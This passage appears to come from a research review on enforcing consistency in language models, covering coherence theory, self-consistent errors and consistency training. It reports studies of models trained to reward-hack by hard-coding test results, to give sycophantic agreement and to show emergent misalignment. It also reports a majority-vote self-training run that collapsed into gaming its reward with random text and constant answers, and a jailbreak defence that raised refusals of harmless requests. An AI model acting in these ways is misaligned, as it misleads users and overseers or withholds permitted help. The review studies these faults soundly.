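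Olsson reached a similar conclusion with a different proof in the 2005 book *Against Coherence*. In the proof, two witnesses make the same report, and the prior probability of what they say varies from case to case. For any measure that gives different degrees of coherence in different cases, there is some probability of the witnesses being reliable at which the more coherent pair of reports is less likely to be true. The proof assumes that the witnesses are individually credible and independent, and that coherence depends only on the probabilities of what they say. It holds fixed only factors that are independent of coherence, so the prior probability of the report is allowed to vary.

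Huemer (2006), in a review of *Against Coherence*, questions the last two assumptions. A witness who repeats an unlikely story several times adds little coherence, while several witnesses who tell it independently add a lot, although the statements are the same. So coherence may depend on the sources as well as on what they say. Huemer also notes that if the prior probability of each statement is fixed, sets that score as more coherent on one existing measure are more likely to be true.

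The results show that greater coherence doesn't always make truth more likely, but coherence may still be a useful guide. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Staffan Angere found in computer simulations that, for almost all the established measures of coherence, the more coherent set was usually also the more probable. Hartmann and Trpin propose a new measure that they say tracks truth better than its rivals, and argue that coherence is probably the best available guide when there is no direct evidence.

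A contradictory set of statements cannot be entirely true, so there is still reason to resolve contradictions. But when several consistent sets could replace it, the most coherent one is not necessarily the most probable.

### The conditions for a gain

Enforcing consistency should make yes-or-no answers more accurate when the constraints are true, the model's confidence is informative, and its errors are not shared. People can check the first condition by reading a sample of the constraints, as Kassner and colleagues did with BeliefBank's rules.

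Testing whether confidence can identify the right answer requires a sample of conflicting answers for which the right one is known. If the answer with the higher confidence is right in 70% of these conflicts, keeping it will fix more errors than it introduces. If it is right in only half, the repair will make the answers consistent without making them more accurate. The confidences must usually be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but they don't have to be exact.

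The third condition allowed several weakly held true beliefs to outweigh a confident mistake in the pine example. It is also the hardest to meet, because all of a model's answers come from the same weights and training data. When a model gives the same answer to several wordings of a question, that agreement may be weaker evidence than agreement among independent sources.

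## Does enforcing consistency entrench shared errors?

Comparing answers can't reveal an error that all of them share. If enforcing consistency also strengthens such errors, a consistency score won't show the harm. Most of the evidence comes from studies that compare repeated samples, answers to different versions of a prompt, or a model's answers with its own judgement of them. None of these studies enforce rules such as "birds have feet", so they provide only indirect evidence about logical constraints.

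### Wrong answers that every sample repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if the model gives the same wrong answer every time. They generate the model's default answer by always picking the most likely next word, sample 15 more answers at random, and use an NLI model to check whether all 16 mean the same thing.

They counted these errors in nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. The larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their mistakes. All nine models date from 2024, and the trend may be different for current ones.

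Tan and colleagues then tested several ways of detecting wrong answers. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions. Each figure is the chance that the method rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing would score 50%.

| Detection method | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the words in the answer | 82% | 63% |
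| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 76% | 63% |
| Variation in meaning between samples | 88% | 46% |
| Probe on the model's activations | 92% | 79% |
| The same probe plus one on a second model | 94% | 87% |

Measuring variation between samples did worse than guessing at detecting self-consistent errors. That follows almost directly from the definition, because these errors don't vary and some right answers do. The probe's drop is more informative because, even though the probe was trained on labelled answers, it was worse at distinguishing self-consistent errors from right answers than other errors.

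A second model helped because different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. The larger model probably makes fewer errors overall, which would partly explain the low overlap. But a small second model also helped. When Qwen2.5-7B answered the science questions, adding a 3B Llama model raised the detection score from 82.5% to 84.5%, and adding the 70B model raised it to 87.9%.

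Logical constraints can also expose some of these errors. If a model always denies that a sparrow has feet, more samples will not reveal the mistake, but the rule that birds have feet may. However, an answer that never varies usually comes with high confidence, so a solver may change a true belief to keep it, as in the pine example. If the error belongs to a wider misconception, such as that whales are fish, the related answers may all be consistent with it, leaving no contradiction to detect.

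### Are more consistent models more reliable?

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, asked models to produce something with a given property, then check their own work. In one test, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, then tries to answer the new question. Each test's score is 0 if the two steps agree no more often than chance and 1 if they always agree.

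They ran 12 such tests on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, covering 491 concepts. For the medical concepts, they compared each model's consistency scores with how often it repeated doctor-confirmed mistakes about patients' cases. More consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even after adjusting for accuracy on standard medical questions. A 0.1 higher consistency score was associated with about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake.

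This comparison is between models, and with only ten of them, some other difference could easily explain the pattern. Within a single model, there were not clearly more mistakes on the concepts it applied more consistently. A consistency score 0.1 higher went with only about 1.5% higher odds of a mistake, well within the margin of error.

The link also became much weaker when Mancoridis and Hitzig left out one test, in which the model gives a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and then judges it. A high score on this test may reflect a weakness, because a model that approves incomplete reasoning may also leave out warnings that a patient needs. More generally, a model that approves whatever it has written will look consistent. The study measured consistency without changing it, so it can't show whether making a model more consistent would cause more mistakes.

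### Training flawed models to agree with themselves

Africa and Mani did change consistency, in the experiments whose plain self-training baseline came up earlier. They made 108 flawed models from seven open ones, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, by training each to have one of four faults:

- Reward hacking can mean, for example, writing code that contains the expected test results but doesn't solve the problem.
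- Emergent misalignment is harmful behaviour that spreads from a narrow kind of training to unrelated situations. These models learned to give risky financial advice, and the test asked them other things, such as what they would do as ruler of the world.
- The sycophantic models saw about 20 mathematics problems to which the user had given the right answer. The test gave them wrong answers to confirm.
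- The fourth fault was a false shortcut, which was to treat the word "ambiance" in a restaurant review as a sign that the review was positive.

Next, they trained the flawed models with seven consistency methods. Five of these have the model write new training answers:

- It writes three answers and keeps the one in which it is most confident.
- It writes three answers using different ways of choosing words, and a small ranking model picks the best.
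- It answers in several formats, and the answer stays in the training data only if it matches the answer in at least one other format.
- It writes a draft and then revises it.
- It writes an answer, scores it, and learns to produce both the score and the answer.

The other two methods use pairs of prompts, one plain and one with a misleading cue, such as a user's wrong opinion. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) trains the model to respond to the misleading prompt as it does to the plain one. Activation consistency training (ACT) instead trains the model's activations on the two prompts to match.

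The table shows how often each fault became less common, across all seven methods, and the average change in percentage points.

| Fault | Runs in which it fell | Five answer-writing methods | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −9.1 | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −1.8 | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| False shortcut | 50% | −0.3 | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +4.2 | +10.0 | +18.8 |

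Consistency training mostly reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment but increased sycophancy. Africa and Mani suggest that the training strengthens habits that are already stable. The sycophantic models nearly always followed the same pattern of confirmation and praise, while reward hacking took many forms. When an 8B and a 70B model wrote training answers to the same prompts, their answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

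BCT and ACT may have produced large reductions because they left the models too impaired to exploit a scoring rule. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, models trained with these methods averaged 26% and 28%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The paper reports about 52% for the other five methods, but its breakdown by model gives an average of 25% for every Mistral run. Both figures can't be right, so it is unclear how much damage each method did.

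The results also depended on the starting model. Under the five answer-writing methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B but fell by 0.2 points in the version already trained as an assistant. In all ten runs on the two 70B models, reward hacking rose, by 23 points on average, and emergent misalignment fell. Africa and Mani ran each 70B experiment only once, so they treat their findings on model size as exploratory.

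### When does picking the best answer make a fault worse?

Several of these methods generate a few answers and keep the one with the highest score. Africa and Mani prove that if higher-scoring answers are more likely to have a fault, the answer kept is at least as likely to have it as one picked at random. This effect gets stronger as the number of answers grows. If higher-scoring answers are less likely to have the fault, keeping the highest-scoring one makes the fault less common.

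Suppose a user says that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8, when it is 6. Half of a model's replies have a high score and half have a low one. The model wrongly agrees with the user in 80% of the high-scoring replies and 40% of the low-scoring ones, so a random reply agrees 60% of the time. If the model writes three replies and keeps the one with the highest score, it keeps a low-scoring reply only when all three score low, which happens one time in eight. The chance that it agrees with the user is then 7/8 × 80% + 1/8 × 40% = 75%. If the 80% and 40% were swapped, choosing the highest-scoring of three replies would lower the chance from 60% to 45%.

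The proof applies to any fault, including a factual error. Choosing the most confident answer therefore makes a model more accurate only if its confident answers are right more often than its less confident ones. Much the same is true of using a constraint solver.

In the experiments, however, the score was usually only weakly related to whether an answer had the fault. In most cases, the share of faulty answers differed by less than 10 percentage points between high-scoring and low-scoring answers. Africa and Mani also varied the number of answers to choose from, using Llama 3.1 8B models trained to hack rewards. Reward hacking fell by 15% to 22%, depending on the method, when there was only one answer and therefore no choice, but by only 7% to 10% when there were sixteen.

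They conclude that much of the effect comes from a shift in the training data. The new training answers differ from the model's usual output in content and style, even when nobody selects among them. Replacing half of the answers with ones from another 8B model reduced reward hacking further, but answers from a stronger 70B model nearly eliminated the reduction. They say that a full causal explanation is still missing.

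Selection seems to matter more for sycophancy, which didn't rise under plain self-training. But when Africa and Mani compared matching runs, only one of the five answer-writing methods raised sycophancy significantly more than the baseline. Selection also wasn't the only difference, because the baseline used the model's default answer while most of the other methods sampled at random. In a separate test where an outside reward model chose the answers, sycophancy rose in 18 of 20 runs, but by only 1.5 points on average.

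### Why similar training reduced sycophancy elsewhere

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, got the opposite result with BCT and their own method, ACT. They took multiple-choice questions and added a user remark favouring a wrong answer, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?" For BCT, the model first answered the question without the remark, and they used that answer as the training target for the question with the remark.

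The table shows how often each model avoided the user's wrong answer, and its accuracy on plain MMLU questions.

| Model | Avoided it, before | After BCT | After ACT | MMLU, before | After BCT | After ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 61.6% | 58.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 76.9% | 78.7% | 77.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 65.9% | 66.0% | 66.5% |
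| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 81.4% | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |

BCT reduced sycophancy in every model and barely changed MMLU accuracy. ACT reduced sycophancy about as much, except in Gemini, but lowered MMLU accuracy by about 2.5 points in Gemini and the smallest Gemma. Training each model on its own current answers was important. Gemini's MMLU accuracy fell to 66.4% when Irpan and colleagues instead trained it on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model.

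BCT trains a model to keep the answer it gives to the plain question when the user adds a suggestion or another irrelevant remark, even if that answer is wrong. It was not meant to teach the model new facts, so it is unsurprising that the knowledge scores hardly changed.

The two studies differ in their starting models, and therefore in their targets. Ordinary models usually answer plain questions without flattery, so their answers are good targets. Africa and Mani started with models that were already sycophantic, and say that even these models' answers to plain prompts were often sycophantic. This doesn't fully explain the difference in results, because the plain prompt in their example is a question about the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, with no opinion for the model to agree with. The damage reflected in their MMLU scores may also have contributed.

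Irpan and colleagues acknowledge the same risk, warning that their method could make a model consistently unsafe if the model doesn't already behave well on plain prompts. When they trained models to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals, they used only harmful requests that the model refused in their plain form. BCT cut the success rate of jailbreaks against Gemini from 67.8% to 2.9% on one test. But on a set of harmless requests that looked harmful, the share that Gemini answered also fell, from 98.1% to 73.1%.

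BCT always trains the model's answer to the altered prompt to match its answer to the plain one. A logical constraint doesn't specify which of the conflicting beliefs should change, so if the labels or the model's confidence favour the wrong one, training will spread the error to related answers.

### Rewarding the most common answer

Repeated training can also go wrong when the model keeps generating its own targets. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write 32 solutions to each mathematics problem. They then used reinforcement learning to reward every solution whose final answer matched the most common one, without using the true answer.

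At first this worked very well, and at its peak the model was about twice as accurate on new competition problems as before training. On two of the three training sets, its peak accuracy roughly matched the best result from training with the true answers. On DAPO, the third and hardest set, it reached about 75% of the final accuracy from training with the true answers.

On DAPO, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed. The reward jumped at the same time because the model had found an easier way to make its answers agree, which was to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This strategy maximizes consistency, much like answering "false" to every statement. Accuracy also collapsed on an easier training set after longer training.

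*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives a clearer example from science problems. After 846 steps of similar training, Qwen2.5-3B correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave its final answer as 0. It also derived the right formula for the top speed of a wheel, then answered 0. Both answers earned the full reward because all the samples agreed on them.

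Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to prevent or delay the collapse:

- They stopped training when accuracy peaked on a small set of problems with known answers.
- They took the most common answers from the original model and kept them fixed, so that the targets could not change with the model. This did about as well as the original method and was more stable.
- They trained only on the easiest third of the problems. The model's own agreement was enough to identify these, so this needed no labels.

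Deductive Closure Training resembles the second option if it labels its statements only once. Generator-validator training creates new data in each round, and by the third round it had lost most of an early gain on arithmetic planning problems.

Even without a collapse, rewarding the most common answer can strengthen errors. Suppose a model answers 12 in 40% of its samples and 15 in 35%, and 15 is right. With enough samples, 12 will nearly always be the most common answer, so training makes it even more likely. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) offers a proof that the probability of the model's most likely answer approaches 1 under this kind of training, whether or not the answer is right.

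That argument treats each question separately, but training on one question also changes the answers to others. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, use this to explain the early gains. Each training step combines the changes from many problems. Correct labels partly push the model in a common direction, so their combined effect grows in proportion to the number of problems. If the wrong labels push in unrelated directions, their combined effect grows only with the square root of their number, so a hundred of them push about ten times as hard as one.

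Wilson and colleagues tested this by replacing some of the true labels with wrong ones and measuring how much the direction of training changed. On their scale, 1 means training moves in the same direction as with true labels, 0 means the direction is unrelated, and a negative number means it is partly opposite.

| How they chose the wrong labels | About 20% wrong | About 31% wrong |
|---|---|---|
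| At random | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| By a rule that favoured short solutions | 0.29 | −0.13 |

The true value can't exceed 1, but estimates can. Random errors left the direction unchanged, while the same number of errors with a common pattern nearly destroyed it. Errors from majority voting behaved like random ones, scoring 0.997.

They also trained Qwen3-4B for 20 steps with majority answers as labels. Before training, its most common answer was wrong on 66 of 134 hard problems held out from training. Afterwards, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling without training would produce. So a model can correct some of its majority errors by learning from other problems. True labels still worked better, raising the accuracy of the majority answer on a wider set of 500 problems from 74.7% to 84.5%, compared with 77.2% for majority labels.

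Wilson and colleagues expect majority labels to fail when errors follow a common pattern, as with widespread misconceptions. They trained only on mathematics, so they haven't tested this. The same reasoning suggests that a false rule would do more harm in consistency training than scattered mistakes. If the constraints include "birds can fly", the labels for penguins, ostriches and kiwis will all be wrong in the same way, and the errors will reinforce each other. Isolated bad implications, such as "an orange is an apple", have less in common and might mostly cancel out.
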